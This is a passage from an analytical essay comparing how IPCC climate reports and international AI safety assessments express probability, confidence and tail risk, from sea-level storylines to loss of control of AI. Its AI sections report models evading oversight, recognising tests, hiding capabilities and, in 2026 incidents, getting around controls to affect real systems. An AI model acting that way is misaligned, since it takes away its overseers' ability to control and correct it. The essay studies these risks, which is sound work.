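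The confidence labels could mislead readers. The 0.63–1.60 m range contains the 0.63–1.01 m range, so it is at least as likely to include the true value, yet it has the lower confidence grade. The IPCC based that grade on the evidence for the added ice processes, which is limited and contested. Helgeson, Bradley and Hill's proposal would have given the wider range more confidence.

The dashed curve follows the 83rd percentile of the low-confidence projections, so at least one of the four distributions leaves a 17% chance of a higher rise. Readers can therefore also easily mistake the curve for a worst case. It applies only to very high emissions. There were enough studies to make low-confidence projections only for a low and a very high scenario, but current policies point to emissions between the two. A government that expects those policies to continue therefore has no high-end figure for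 the emissions it expects.

Projections for 2300 differ too much for a single range to be very useful. Under very high emissions, the ice-cliff model gives a sea-level rise of 9.5–16.2 m, and the other methods give 1.7–6.3 m. An average would fall between the two ranges, where no method supports it.

### Low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes

The 2021 assessment put the 2 m case in a new category for low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes, defined as those whose probability is "low or not well known" but whose impacts could be high. Kopp and colleagues explain that "not well known" is the important part of this definition for sea level.

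A planner learns from the label that scientists consider an outcome possible and serious enough to plan for, but not whether they estimated a low probability or had no estimate. These two cases call for different responses. An insurer can price a 1% chance of a flood, but if the chance is unknown, it has to add a large margin or refuse cover.

The label is also ambiguous about what is unlikely. The 2 m case requires both very high emissions, which are improbable under current policies, and rapid ice loss, whose probability is unknown. A reader who sees only "low-likelihood" may conclude that the ice is probably stable, although nobody has established this.

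### Storylines

The IPCC uses storylines to describe some outcomes outside the likely range. A storyline is a physically or causally coherent account of how an outcome could happen, given without a probability. The one for high sea-level rise begins with strong warming. Floating ice shelves break up sooner than projected, and the ice behind them becomes unstable around much of Antarctica. Greenland also loses ice faster than expected. Together these changes could add more than a metre to the rise by 2100.

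The storyline gives planners a sequence of events to watch for. If the ice shelves are holding, the sequence has not yet begun. The storyline also gives them an amount of sea-level rise to test a port or a power station against. The IPCC also used a storyline to describe a world in which climate sensitivity is above the range it considers very likely.

The planner still doesn't know how likely the whole chain is, and may overestimate it because each added step makes the story more convincing while lowering the chain's probability. For example, if a chain has four steps and each has a 50% chance once the previous one has happened, the whole chain has about a 6% chance (0.5⁴).

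Another weakness of the sea-level storyline is that its steps appear in a box in the chapter but in none of the main figures or tables. Readers of the summary see a dashed curve labelled as a storyline, with no explanation of the steps.

### Deciding without a reliable probability

*The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024) describes a family of methods for choosing policies when experts can't predict the future. Planners test each option against many plausible futures, look for options that perform acceptably in most of them, and build in ways to change course. The methods aim to get people to agree on an action even if they disagree about the forecast. Much of the usual advice on risk, by contrast, assumes that experts first predict the future and officials then choose the best policy for it.

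One such method, adaptation pathways, begins with the point at which a plan stops working, such as a 1 m rise in sea level that might cause a coastal defence to fail. Planners estimate the earliest and latest dates at which that could happen, work out how long the next measure takes to build, and choose a warning sign that leaves enough time to build it. The 2021 assessment supports this with charts of when the sea might pass levels from 0.5 m to 2 m. For the lower levels, the main uncertainty is when the sea will reach them.

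An example with invented costs shows how much planners can decide without a probability. A town can build a low wall for 100 million, which is enough for a sea-level rise of 1 m, or a high wall for 300 million. It can also build a low wall on wide foundations for 130 million and raise it later for another 150 million. If the sea overtops a low wall, the damage costs 1,000 million.

| Option | Total cost if the rise stays below 1 m | Total cost if the rise approaches 2 m |
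|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 100 million | 1,100 million |
| High wall | 300 million | 300 million |
| Low wall on wide foundations | 130 million | 280 million |

The wall on wide foundations is cheaper than the high wall in both futures, so the town can reject the high wall without estimating how likely each future is. Compared with the ordinary low wall, the wide foundations cost 30 million more if the rise is small and save 820 million if it is large. On average, they are worth the money if the chance of a large rise is above about 3.5% (30 ÷ 850). The town only needs to know whether the chance is above that threshold, not whether it is 5% or 20%. It must also notice the faster rise early enough to raise the wall.

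Public bodies already use methods like these. The Dutch government uses adaptation pathways to plan flood protection and water supply, and the US Bureau of Reclamation worked with seven states to test how different ways of managing the Colorado River would perform in many possible futures. California took a simpler approach. Its 2018 guidance recommended the 83rd percentile of projected sea-level rise for decisions where planners could accept some risk. Where planners were extremely averse to risk, it recommended a scenario based on a global rise of 2.5 m by 2100.

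Planners cannot use these methods to decide which futures are plausible enough to include. Before they can test a dam or a sea wall against the worst case, someone has to decide how bad the worst case can be, and that involves a judgement about probability even if nobody writes a number down. US government officials lowered their highest sea-level scenario from 2.5 m in 2017 to 2.0 m in 2022 because of the IPCC's 2021 assessment.

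### What a published range leaves open

In 2021 the IPCC judged that climate sensitivity is likely between 2.5°C and 4°C and very likely between 2°C and 5°C. A reader who uses these ranges to estimate the probability of a value above 6°C will get different answers depending on which probability distribution she fits to them.

A common choice for climate sensitivity is the lognormal curve, which is a bell curve for the logarithm of a quantity and therefore stretches further on the high side. Suppose it has 66% of the probability between 2.5°C and 4°C, and 17% on each side. The median is then the square root of 2.5 × 4, or 3.16°C. Since 83% of the probability lies below 4°C, that value is 0.954 standard deviations above the median on the logarithmic scale. The standard deviation of the logarithm is therefore ln(4 ÷ 3.16) ÷ 0.954, or about 0.246. A sensitivity of 6°C is 2.6 standard deviations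 above the median on the same scale, which leaves about 0.5% of the probability beyond it.

If the lognormal curve instead has 90% of its probability between 2°C and 5°C, its middle value is the same, but its spread is about 0.279 and the chance of more than 6°C is about 1%. This curve fits the very likely range but not the likely range, because only 60% of its probability is between 2.5°C and 4°C.

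A curve with a much heavier tail can also match both ranges. Suppose there is a 5% chance that sensitivity exceeds 5°C, and that beyond this point the chance of exceeding a value falls by a factor of eight each time the value doubles. This is a power law, which falls more slowly than the tail of a lognormal curve. The chance of more than 6°C is then 5% × (5 ÷ 6)³, or 2.9%.

| Curve | Chance above 6°C | Chance above 10°C |
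|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, 66% between 2.5°C and 4°C | 0.5% | About 1 in 700,000 |
| Lognormal, 90% between 2°C and 5°C | 1.1% | About 1 in 56,000 |
| Power-law tail, 5% above 5°C | 2.9% | 1 in 160 |

The curves' probabilities of exceeding 6°C differ by a factor of about six, and those of exceeding 10°C by a factor of more than 4,000. Evidence about the middle of the distribution cannot show which curve is right. Physical limits and evidence from past climates can help, and may well rule out the power law, but the experts have to make that argument because readers cannot work it out from the published ranges.

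### Weitzman, Nordhaus and the weight of the tail

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that a heavy tail of extreme outcomes can dominate the expected damage. Researchers have to estimate the spread of a distribution from limited data. If they are unsure of the spread, they must give some probability to a wide one, in which extremes are more common, and this makes the tail heavier.

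Weitzman combined this with a standard assumption in economics, that extra income is worth more to people the poorer they are. In his model, this value rises without limit as income approaches zero. If the probability of ruin falls more slowly than this value rises, the expected loss is infinite, a result he called the dismal theorem.

The power-law curve shows how this can happen. Suppose that a sensitivity of 5–10°C would cause 100 units of damage, and that each doubling makes the damage ten times worse:

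| Sensitivity | Chance | Damage | Chance × damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10°C | 4.4% | 100 | 4.4 |
| 10–20°C | 0.55% | 1,000 | 5.5 |
| 20–40°C | 0.068% | 10,000 | 6.8 |

Each row adds more than the one before, so the total grows without limit. Under the lognormal curve with 90% of its probability between 2°C and 5°C, the 10–20°C row would add only about 0.02.

Weitzman thought analysts have to cap the loss somewhere, for instance by putting a finite value on the survival of civilisation, rather than conclude that society should spend everything it has on cutting emissions. How much to spend then depends heavily on the cap, for which there is little evidence. He averaged 22 published studies and put the chance of a climate sensitivity above 10°C at about 1%, which is higher than the IPCC's later ranges suggest.

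The economist William Nordhaus's reply, *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), showed that the infinite loss appears only under particular assumptions about the tail and about people's preferences. If income near zero has unlimited value, society should give up almost everything to avoid even a tiny chance of extinction, but people do not behave this way towards asteroids or other remote dangers.

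Nordhaus also objected that governments can learn and change course. In his climate-economy model, a very high climate sensitivity led to economic catastrophe only if damages also rose very steeply and governments failed to cut emissions. Weitzman answered in 2011 that the climate responds slowly, so a correction might come too late. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* describes his view that analysts could measure the tail risks only when it was too late to avoid the consequences.

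Nordhaus has the stronger argument about infinity, because a theory that assigns an infinite expected loss to every remote chance of extinction cannot help a government choose between those risks. But Weitzman's practical point still holds, since the power-law curve gives a much larger expected loss than the lognormal curves under any high but finite cap on losses. Assessors can also examine Nordhaus's factual claim about learning by asking, for each danger, whether warning signs would appear while there was still time to act.

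### Events of poorly known likelihood

The IPCC has given these questions their own chapter in its seventh assessment. According to the World Meteorological Organization's announcement *WCRP and IPCC Join Forces on High-Impact Events* (2025), experts agreed the outline at a meeting in Kuala Lumpur in December 2024. The chapter, in the volume on physical science, will cover abrupt changes, low-likelihood high-impact events and critical thresholds, including tipping points. Beyond a tipping point, part of the climate system reorganises, often abruptly or irreversibly. The Swiss climate scientist Thomas Stocker had campaigned unsuccessfully since 2020 for an entire special report on tipping points.

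In November 2025, just before the assessment's authors first met, the IPCC and the World Climate Research Programme (WCRP) held a three-day workshop on the subject in Paris. The workshop report, *Earth system high-impact events, tipping points and their consequences* (WCRP and IPCC, 2026), appeared in June 2026. Its recommendations are the participants' own, and the IPCC has not endorsed them.

The participants agreed that the term "low-likelihood" wrongly implies that the IPCC has assessed a probability and found it low. They proposed replacing it with "High Impact Potential", for events "whose probability is not well known" but whose impacts would be severe on a large scale. They debated alternatives such as "possible" and "plausible" but chose "potential" because they wanted wording that did not imply a probability.

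The new term removes a source of false reassurance, but its proposed definition covers only outcomes whose probability is unknown. The 2021 category also included outcomes with a low probability. Under the new definition, a catastrophe that experts can confidently put at 1% would need another name. Assessors would do better to keep both groups and label them separately. The chapter's agreed title still contains the phrase that the workshop advised the IPCC to drop.

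The participants also recommended storylines that follow an event through all three IPCC working groups, from the physical change to its effects on people and on efforts to cut emissions. They wanted authors to compare worlds where a tipping point is crossed with worlds where it is not. An official could then see how much damage comes from the loss of the Amazon rainforest, for example, and how much from warming alone, even if nobody can give the probability of that loss.

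The workshop's communication sessions suggested that scientists talking to the public start with what people already experience and avoid abstract doomsday scenarios. Scientists could explain what they know, what is less certain and what they are doing about it. This is sensible advice for an interview, but in an assessment it could cause authors to omit the worst outcomes, which are often the most abstract.

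One of the big unanswered questions listed in the same sessions was "How likely are they to happen?" WCRP is preparing its own assessment of these events to inform the IPCC's chapter, and its authors have considered using expert elicitation to estimate the thresholds and risks.

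## How international AI assessments describe extreme outcomes

The international AI assessments do not give a probability for loss of control, and they lack the IPCC's vocabulary for explaining why the number is missing. They use ordinary English, so readers have to work out from context how strongly to interpret a word such as "plausible".

### Loss of control in three editions

The interim edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in May 2024 before a summit in Seoul, stated that experts disagreed about how plausible loss of control was, when it might happen and how hard it would be to mitigate. The first full edition, published in January 2025, reported that some experts considered loss of control in the next several years implausible, some considered it likely, and some gave it a modest likelihood that deserved attention because the harm would be so severe.

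In the February 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues again write that expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control "varies greatly", but they describe only two groups. Some experts consider it implausible, and others think it "sufficiently likely" to merit attention given its potential severity. Bengio and colleagues no longer list experts who think it likely as a separate group, and they no longer mention the next several years. Readers comparing the two editions cannot tell whether experts changed their minds or the writers only condensed the text.

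Experts in the two groups can also have the same probability estimate. Suppose two experts both estimate a 1% chance of human extinction. One calls that implausible, and the other thinks it is more than enough to act on. They differ about how much risk society should accept, but the 2026 wording would present this as a disagreement about likelihood. The wording also doesn't give the share of experts in each group, so "varies greatly" could describe a field in which half the experts expect loss of control or one in which 2% do.

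Anyone estimating a probability also needs a single definition of the event, and Bengio and colleagues use two. In their chapter on loss of control, regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible", while in their executive summary and glossary, there must be "no clear path" to regaining it. If an AI agent copied itself across several cloud providers, and engineers knew from the first day how to remove it but needed a year and billions of dollars to do so, that would be loss of control only under the first definition. In a footnote, they also set aside passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they can no longer take them back. An expert who mainly fears this outcome does not clearly belong in either group.

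Bengio and colleagues conclude that loss of control is a risk "with uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity". This description is accurate and avoids the false reassurance of the IPCC's "low-likelihood" label. But it does little to help a minister decide how much to spend, because it would apply equally to an asteroid strike before anyone had surveyed the asteroids.

The assessments do much better at explaining why experts disagree. They list three things that loss of control would require, and experts disagree about all three: AI systems capable enough to undermine human control, a tendency to use that capability harmfully, and people who deploy the systems where they can do damage.

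For capability, the chapter lists seven abilities that would matter, including deception, evading oversight and self-replication. For harmful tendencies, it describes how training can go wrong. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location, because it had learned the wrong goal even though its training examples were correct. For deployment, the chapter covers how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can access and what it has permission to do. For example, a customer service chatbot has far fewer opportunities to cause harm than an agent that can rent its own computers.

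An example with invented numbers shows why this breakdown is useful:

| Step | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems become capable enough | 80% | 80% |
| If so, they tend to act against people's intentions | 50% | 5% |
| If so, people deploy them where they can do damage | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of all three | 20% | 2% |

The two experts' totals differ by a factor of ten only because they disagree about the second step. A government that wanted to resolve the disagreement would fund research on how training shapes what AI systems pursue, since better forecasts of capability would not help. The IPCC grades how much scientists agree, but readers have to find the chapter's traceable account to learn what they disagree about.

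### Undefined words and ungraded findings

The glossary of the 2026 Safety Report has more than 100 entries. It defines "probabilistic", and it defines "risk" as "the combination of the probability and severity of a harm", but it has no entry for "likely", "plausible" or any level of confidence. The preliminary report by the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has neither a glossary nor a likelihood scale.

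The word "likely" can cover very different probabilities. Bengio and colleagues write that AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks", a forecast that an informed person could dispute. They also write that protective measures "will likely fail to prevent some AI-related incidents", which is close to certain, since thousands of incidents have already been reported. IPCC authors could have called the second claim "virtually certain".

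The lack of confidence grades matters most for the report's firmest claims. The executive summary states flatly that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks". Yet other parts of the report explain why it is hard to prove that a model cannot do something dangerous. A model's performance depends heavily on the test and the wording of the request. Models have also become better at recognising tests, which could allow dangerous capabilities to go undetected.

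An IPCC author team would have had to state its confidence in that finding. Experts probably largely agreed on it, but the evidence came from tests with known weaknesses, so "medium confidence" would have been reasonable. The finding was probably right when it was published, but readers of the summary could not tell that it was less certain than, for example, the finding that criminals use AI to clone voices.

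The Safety Report has some substitutes for grading. Its introduction separates risks with robust empirical evidence, such as harm from AI-generated media, from risks known mainly through modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Its reference list also puts an asterisk beside any paper that an AI company published or whose authors mostly work for one. The IPCC's guidance on uncertainty has no equivalent to the asterisk, which matters in AI because companies often produce the evidence about their own products. For instance, the finding that AI substantially helped people with tasks resembling the acquisition of a biological weapon came from a study by Anthropic, which developed the model.

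Every risk section also describes evidence gaps. The loss of control section lists a lack of detailed threat modelling (working out step by step how the harm would occur) and of "uncertainty estimation" about how the relevant capabilities and tendencies will develop. Researchers have not agreed on how dangerous a model must be to require mandatory safeguards, and do not know how different capabilities might combine. Describing specific gaps is more useful than only stating "low confidence" because a research funder could turn them into projects.

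Elsewhere in their report, Bengio and colleagues describe methods that AI developers can use to assess risk, including the Delphi method, in which experts answer several rounds of questionnaires, and probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use for complex systems. They apply neither method to their own findings on loss of control.

The Safety Report's chapter on risks opens with a warning that inclusion "does not necessarily imply a risk is likely, severe, or requires policy action". This is reasonable, because the report aims to discuss dangers before the evidence is in, but it removes one of the few clues that readers would otherwise have. IPCC reports leave out most low-confidence findings, so a reader can infer something from a finding's inclusion. The Safety Report gives all eight risks the same treatment under similar headings, and a reader looking for a ranking might fall back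 on length. Loss of control gets eight pages, more than any other risk, and AI-enabled fraud and sexual abuse imagery get five, but nothing suggests that length was meant as a measure of importance.

### Four futures for 2030

How dangerous AI could become depends partly on how capable it becomes. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, developed four scenarios for AI in 2030 in collaboration with the Safety Report:

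| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with much human support | Airliner speeds, which levelled off after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Useful assistants that can complete longer tasks but cannot robustly learn new skills | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Expert collaborators that complete many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Computer chips, which doubled in power about every two years |
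| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people in cognitive tasks and pursue broad goals on their own | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

Each scenario comes with a pathway that could lead to it. In the first, for example, larger training runs might bring diminishing returns, or investors might withdraw. In the fourth, AI systems contribute more and more to AI development. Like the IPCC's storylines, these pathways help an official see what to watch. The historical comparisons give earlier examples of technologies that followed each of the four patterns.

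Bengio and colleagues describe the four scenarios as "all plausible" and do not rank them, explaining that there is little expert consensus on which is most likely. That is a fair reason to withhold a ranking, but "plausible" sets no minimum probability. It could mean that each scenario has at least a 10% chance, or only that none of them contradicts anything known. They use the same word when they report that some experts consider human extinction plausible, and it is hard to believe that they mean the same probability in both places.

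Readers may also treat the scenarios in an unranked list as equally likely, which would give each of the OECD's four scenarios a 25% chance. If the OECD had split "progress accelerates" into one scenario in which AI matches people and another in which it far exceeds them, each of the five scenarios would get 20%, and the total for acceleration would rise from 25% to 40% with no change in the evidence.

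The rest of the chapter is less neutral than the list. It reports that developers could keep increasing computing power at current rates until about 2030 without running into hard limits, and that recent trends suggest continued improvement. It also quotes forecasts from expert surveys. A careful reader could infer that the chapter treats a complete stall as the least likely of the four, but would have to piece this together from about a dozen pages.

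The scenarios also describe capability, not harm. No one has estimated how likely loss of control would be in each, although there would clearly be more opportunity for it in the fourth than in the first.

### "May lead to catastrophic outcomes"

The UN panel is blunter than the Safety Report but less specific. It writes in its executive summary that the gap between fast-improving capabilities and effective ways of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". "May" covers any probability above zero, and the panel does not specify a time period or define "catastrophic".

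Its first example leaves the meaning unclear. The panel explains that novices might use AI maliciously in fields that include biotechnology, disinformation, financial manipulation and fraud. A pandemic started with an engineered virus would clearly be a catastrophe, but few people would put a wave of fraud in the same class, even though it would be very bad. A panel member who worries about scams and one who worries about extinction could both accept the sentence, which may be how it gained broad consensus among 40 people.

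The panel also writes that as AI systems gain more freedom to act, "the risk of losing control of one or more AI agents grows significantly". It doesn't state how large the risk is to begin with, so this could describe a rise from one in a million to one in 100,000 or from 5% to 20%. IPCC reports would normally include a confidence level with such a claim. The UN panel could have done so too, because it has a definite argument that existing oversight cannot reliably detect a model that hides its abilities or intentions.

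This sentence also describes a different event from the one in the Safety Report. Losing control of one agent could mean it deletes a customer database before anyone can stop it. The Safety Report discusses failures like that in a separate section on reliability, and uses "loss of control" only for cases in which recovery is extremely costly or impossible. An official who reads in one report that current systems cannot cause loss of control, and in the other that the risk of it is growing significantly, may think the two bodies disagree, when they may only be using the term for events of very different severity. Bengio helps lead both bodies, so a shared definition should be easy to arrange.

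The panel writes in the same summary, "There are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". Readers learn almost nothing about the probability of a violation from the lack of a guarantee, because no engineer can guarantee that a bridge will stand either, and most bridges are safe. The second half of the panel's sentence is more informative, because it cites accumulating evidence of agents that do violate their instructions.

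The panel is much more exact in its section on economics. It gives estimates of AI's effect on growth that differ by a factor of ten, and identifies the assumptions behind them. At the low end, AI adds less than 1% to productivity over ten years. In the middle, it raises economic output by 5–7%. In one scenario of full automation, output grows roughly tenfold and workers' share of income falls from about 60% towards zero. The panel also reports a large survey in which economists' median forecast for annual productivity growth in the United States was about 1.2% by 2030, and 1.9–2.0% if AI advances rapidly. According to the panel's summary, most of the disagreement remains even when people assume the same rate of AI progress, because they expect labour markets to respond differently.

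A finance minister can use the economic section to see how wide the range of estimates is, what drives it and which facts would narrow it. The panel could not simply copy this format for AI catastrophes, because nobody has data on them comparable to the decades of productivity data that economists have. But the economic section is useful partly because it explains where people disagree and why, and a similar explanation for catastrophes would not require data on past ones.

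### The climate and AI reports side by side

A third international comparison is the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026). The organisation is based in Beijing, and researchers in China and Britain led the work. One contributor, Malcolm Murray, also led a chapter of the 2026 Safety Report, so the two reports are not wholly independent. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* divides AI risks into five areas and describes the evidence and severity separately for each. For "catastrophic and existential risks", it describes real-world exposure as limited, with most of the evidence coming from capability tests and expert judgement. It describes the potential consequences as severe and the likelihood as uncertain.

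Keeping evidence and severity apart is a good idea because it prevents thin evidence from making a harm look small. But the paper then sets priorities by urgency and potential consequences, without considering likelihood or giving numerical thresholds. Urgency depends on how much harm is already occurring, how fast it spreads and how much time remains to intervene. A catastrophe that has never happened scores nothing for current harm, so its urgency depends largely on a guess about the time remaining. The paper partly makes up for this by calling for safety tests before deployment wherever the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse.

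| | IPCC (2021) | Bengio and colleagues | UN panel | World Internet Conference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined probability words | Ten terms with numerical ranges | None | None | None |
| Confidence grades | Five levels, based on evidence and agreement | None; each risk section lists evidence gaps | None | None; a short description of the evidence for each risk area |
| Numbers for extreme outcomes | Sizes and dates, often without a probability | None for loss of control | None, although it gives ranges for economic effects | None |
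| Disagreement | Graded low, medium or high | Groups of experts and their reasons, without a head count | Detailed for economics, sparse for catastrophe | Rarely described |
| Tails | A separate category, low-confidence ranges and storylines | A chapter on severe scenarios; four unranked futures | Brief warnings | A separate category for catastrophic risks |
| Who agrees to the text | Governments, line by line for the summary | The writers, under the chair | The panel's members, by broad consensus | The writing group |

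The bottom row helps to explain the others. Government delegates negotiating a sentence need to know what its words commit them to, and a fixed scale makes that easier. The AI reports don't go through such a negotiation, so they can state plainly that some experts fear extinction, which delegates might well have resisted. But nobody has forced the writers to define their terms.

The IPCC's record is weaker than the table may suggest. Its defined likelihood terms did not give planners a probability for rapid ice loss, and it did not produce its best treatment of low-probability extreme outcomes until its sixth assessment. One of the AI bodies is only on its second report, and the other is on its first.

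### "Could not rule out"

In the Safety Report's clearest warning about biological weapons, Bengio and colleagues write that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests "could not rule out" that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons.

The phrase resembles the IPCC's statement that a sea-level rise approaching 2 m by 2100 "cannot be ruled out". But the IPCC gave an amount, a date, an emissions scenario and a confidence level. The statement about AI gives none of these, and "meaningfully help" could mean anything from saving a novice a few hours of research to enabling a project that would otherwise be impossible.

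Whether a company can rule out a risk also depends on the size of its trial. Suppose a company gives 20 novices an AI model and none of them completes a dangerous task. At 95% confidence, the true success rate could still be as high as 14% (1 − 0.05^(1/20)). If none of 300 novices succeeds, the limit falls to 1%. Even if the model is harmless, only the larger trial could rule out a 5% success rate. Large trials are rare in this field because they are expensive and because publishing instructions for weapons could break national laws or international treaties. Researchers mostly test harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria.

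The companies' findings also differed. OpenAI lacked definitive evidence that its models could cause severe harm and took what it called a "precautionary approach". Anthropic had not found definitive evidence that its model had crossed the company's danger threshold, but could not rule out that further tests would find it. Google DeepMind's model had triggered an early warning in the company's own monitoring scheme. Bengio and colleagues explain these differences in a box in the chapter, but their summary uses the same phrase for all three companies.

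Saying only that companies "could not rule out" a danger also leaves out the evidence that pointed towards it, so readers might take the statement for a formality. One OpenAI model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology experiments. Earlier trials had found that AI gave people little or no extra help with dangerous tasks, but a more recent Anthropic trial found a substantial effect.

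The phrase was good enough for the companies' decision because filters that block dangerous questions are cheap. A government deciding whether to regulate every laboratory that sells synthetic DNA faces much higher costs, so it needs an actual estimate.

### What "low" can mean

AI companies now publish their own assessments of extreme risks, and some summarise the result in a single word. Anthropic, for example, judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models to be low as of July 2026. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals that conflict with what people intended.

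METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, examined this claim in October 2026 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess was that "low" was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and described the company's report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

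The reason a risk is rated low determines how long the rating will last. Suppose a catastrophe requires both a model capable of causing one and a failure of its training and safeguards. The two cases below use invented numbers. The risk is low in the first because the model is weak, and in the second because the training and safeguards are good.

| | Weak model, poor safeguards | Stronger model, good safeguards |
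|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is capable enough | 1% | 50% |
| Chance that training and safeguards fail | 50% | 1% |
| Risk today | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Risk once the first chance rises to 90% | 45% | 0.9% |

Both risks are 0.5% today, and an assessor could call both low. After one large improvement in capability, they differ by a factor of 50. METR's reasoning is closer to the first column, so its agreement with Anthropic is much less reassuring than it sounds. A news report that an independent reviewer had confirmed the "low" rating would be true but would omit METR's reasoning, which is the most important part.

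METR was also not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. A reviewer's agreement with a rating adds little evidence if the reviewer would probably have agreed whether the rating was right or wrong. Anthropic also withheld some examples from the published version of its report, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have assumed.

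International assessments will increasingly have to rely on ratings like this one, because companies know the most about their own models. An assessor who copied only "low" into a summary would repeat Anthropic's rating but leave out METR's reason for accepting it. The IPCC uses traceable accounts to prevent this kind of omission, though they only help if people read them.

### How quickly the findings age

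The 2026 Safety Report covers evidence published before December 2025. Several of its statements about what AI could do were out of date within months:

| February 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI agents reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour | Leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more |
| The length of task that agents can complete doubles about every seven months | The UN panel reports a doubling every four to seven months |
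| A leading model solves about 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test | The best score reaches 88% |
| Models disable oversight in laboratory simulations | Models under test circumvent controls or affect real outside systems |

The last row should be read carefully. The World Internet Conference cites incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026. In OpenAI's case, a model got around its controls and affected real infrastructure. Anthropic had set up its test environments incorrectly, which gave models access to outside systems. Neither company lost control in the severe sense, since people found and stopped what was happening. But officials can no longer assume that such behaviour occurs only in simulations.

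AI has improved just as fast at hacking. According to the UN panel, the best score on a test in which AI agents reproduce known software flaws rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. Bengio and colleagues had counted offensive cyber skills among the abilities that could help an AI system resist attempts to shut it down.

Statements about what AI cannot do reassure people, but they go out of date fastest. The finding that current systems could not cause loss of control relied partly on the observation that agents lost track of long tasks. If the next edition appears in February 2027, 14 months will have passed since the last one stopped collecting evidence. If the length of tasks that agents can complete doubles every seven months, it will have quadrupled by then. At the faster rate that the UN panel shows for the period since October 2024, a doubling every 4.6 months, it will have grown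 about eightfold. Officials who read the 2026 edition in its last month will therefore be reading about "current systems" that companies replaced long before.

The IPCC can wait five to seven years between assessments because the climate system's basic behaviour does not change in that time. AI changes faster, so even a yearly report is slow. The UN panel plans to publish short briefs between its main reports, and its September brief on loss of control came only two months after the preliminary report. But a brief does not correct the older report, which stays online and still describes past capabilities in the present tense. Each statement about capability could easily include a date ("as of November 2025, agents could not...").

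The Safety Report's three conditions for loss of control are still as useful for the models of late 2026 as they were for those of 2025, because they describe how the harm would come about and do not depend on what any particular model can do.

Events have matched some of the OECD scenarios better than others. In "progress stalls", AI capabilities remain largely unchanged after 2025, but by July 2026 the UN panel was reporting that improvement had not slowed and might be accelerating. A stall could still begin later and at a higher level, but the one described in the report did not happen. Bengio and colleagues did not assign probabilities to the four scenarios, so the next edition will have no earlier figures for measuring how much opinion has changed.

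## Where probabilities for extreme AI outcomes come from

The international assessments give no probability for loss of control, but other people have published widely differing figures for outcomes close to it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* (2025) reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while fellow computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks it is effectively zero. An existential catastrophe means human extinction, or something about as bad and as permanent.

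There are no past cases of extreme AI outcomes to count, so researchers estimate their probabilities by asking people, or by modelling how the harm would happen and giving each step a probability. Experts supply most of the probabilities in the models too, so both methods depend heavily on how good their guesses are.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The most quoted figure, a 5% chance of extinction or something similar, comes from a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in the autumn of 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report answers from 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, about 15% of those they contacted. They gave each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question at random:

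| What AI might cause | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause the same within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Extinction through loss of control of AI cannot be more probable than extinction caused by AI in any way, yet its median estimate was twice as high. Naming a mechanism may have made the disaster easier to picture, as adding steps to a storyline does. The 100-year limit did not change the median. Some respondents may think nearly all the danger falls within a century, but the pattern also fits respondents reporting a general level of worry.

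Wording had larger effects elsewhere in the survey. Respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For the automation of every occupation, which is nearly the same thing, the combined forecast did not reach 50% until 2116.

The most extreme case comes from a different survey, published in 2023 by the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies forecasting methods. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) reports that when people gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. When they gave it as "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was about 1 in 15 million.

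Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, responds to this in *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology* (2025). She argues that a researcher who really believed in a one-in-a-million chance would round it to 0% or 1%, not to 5%, and adds that, as far as she knew, nobody had yet repeated the experiment. Her argument is a fair defence of the researchers' sincerity, but many respondents in the Institute's survey evidently had no settled belief, because the form of the question changed their answers so much.

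Some critics think the survey overstates the danger (Scientific American, *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). One suspicion is that worried researchers were more likely to reply. Grace points out that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and that about 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of very advanced AI also had a median estimate of 5%.

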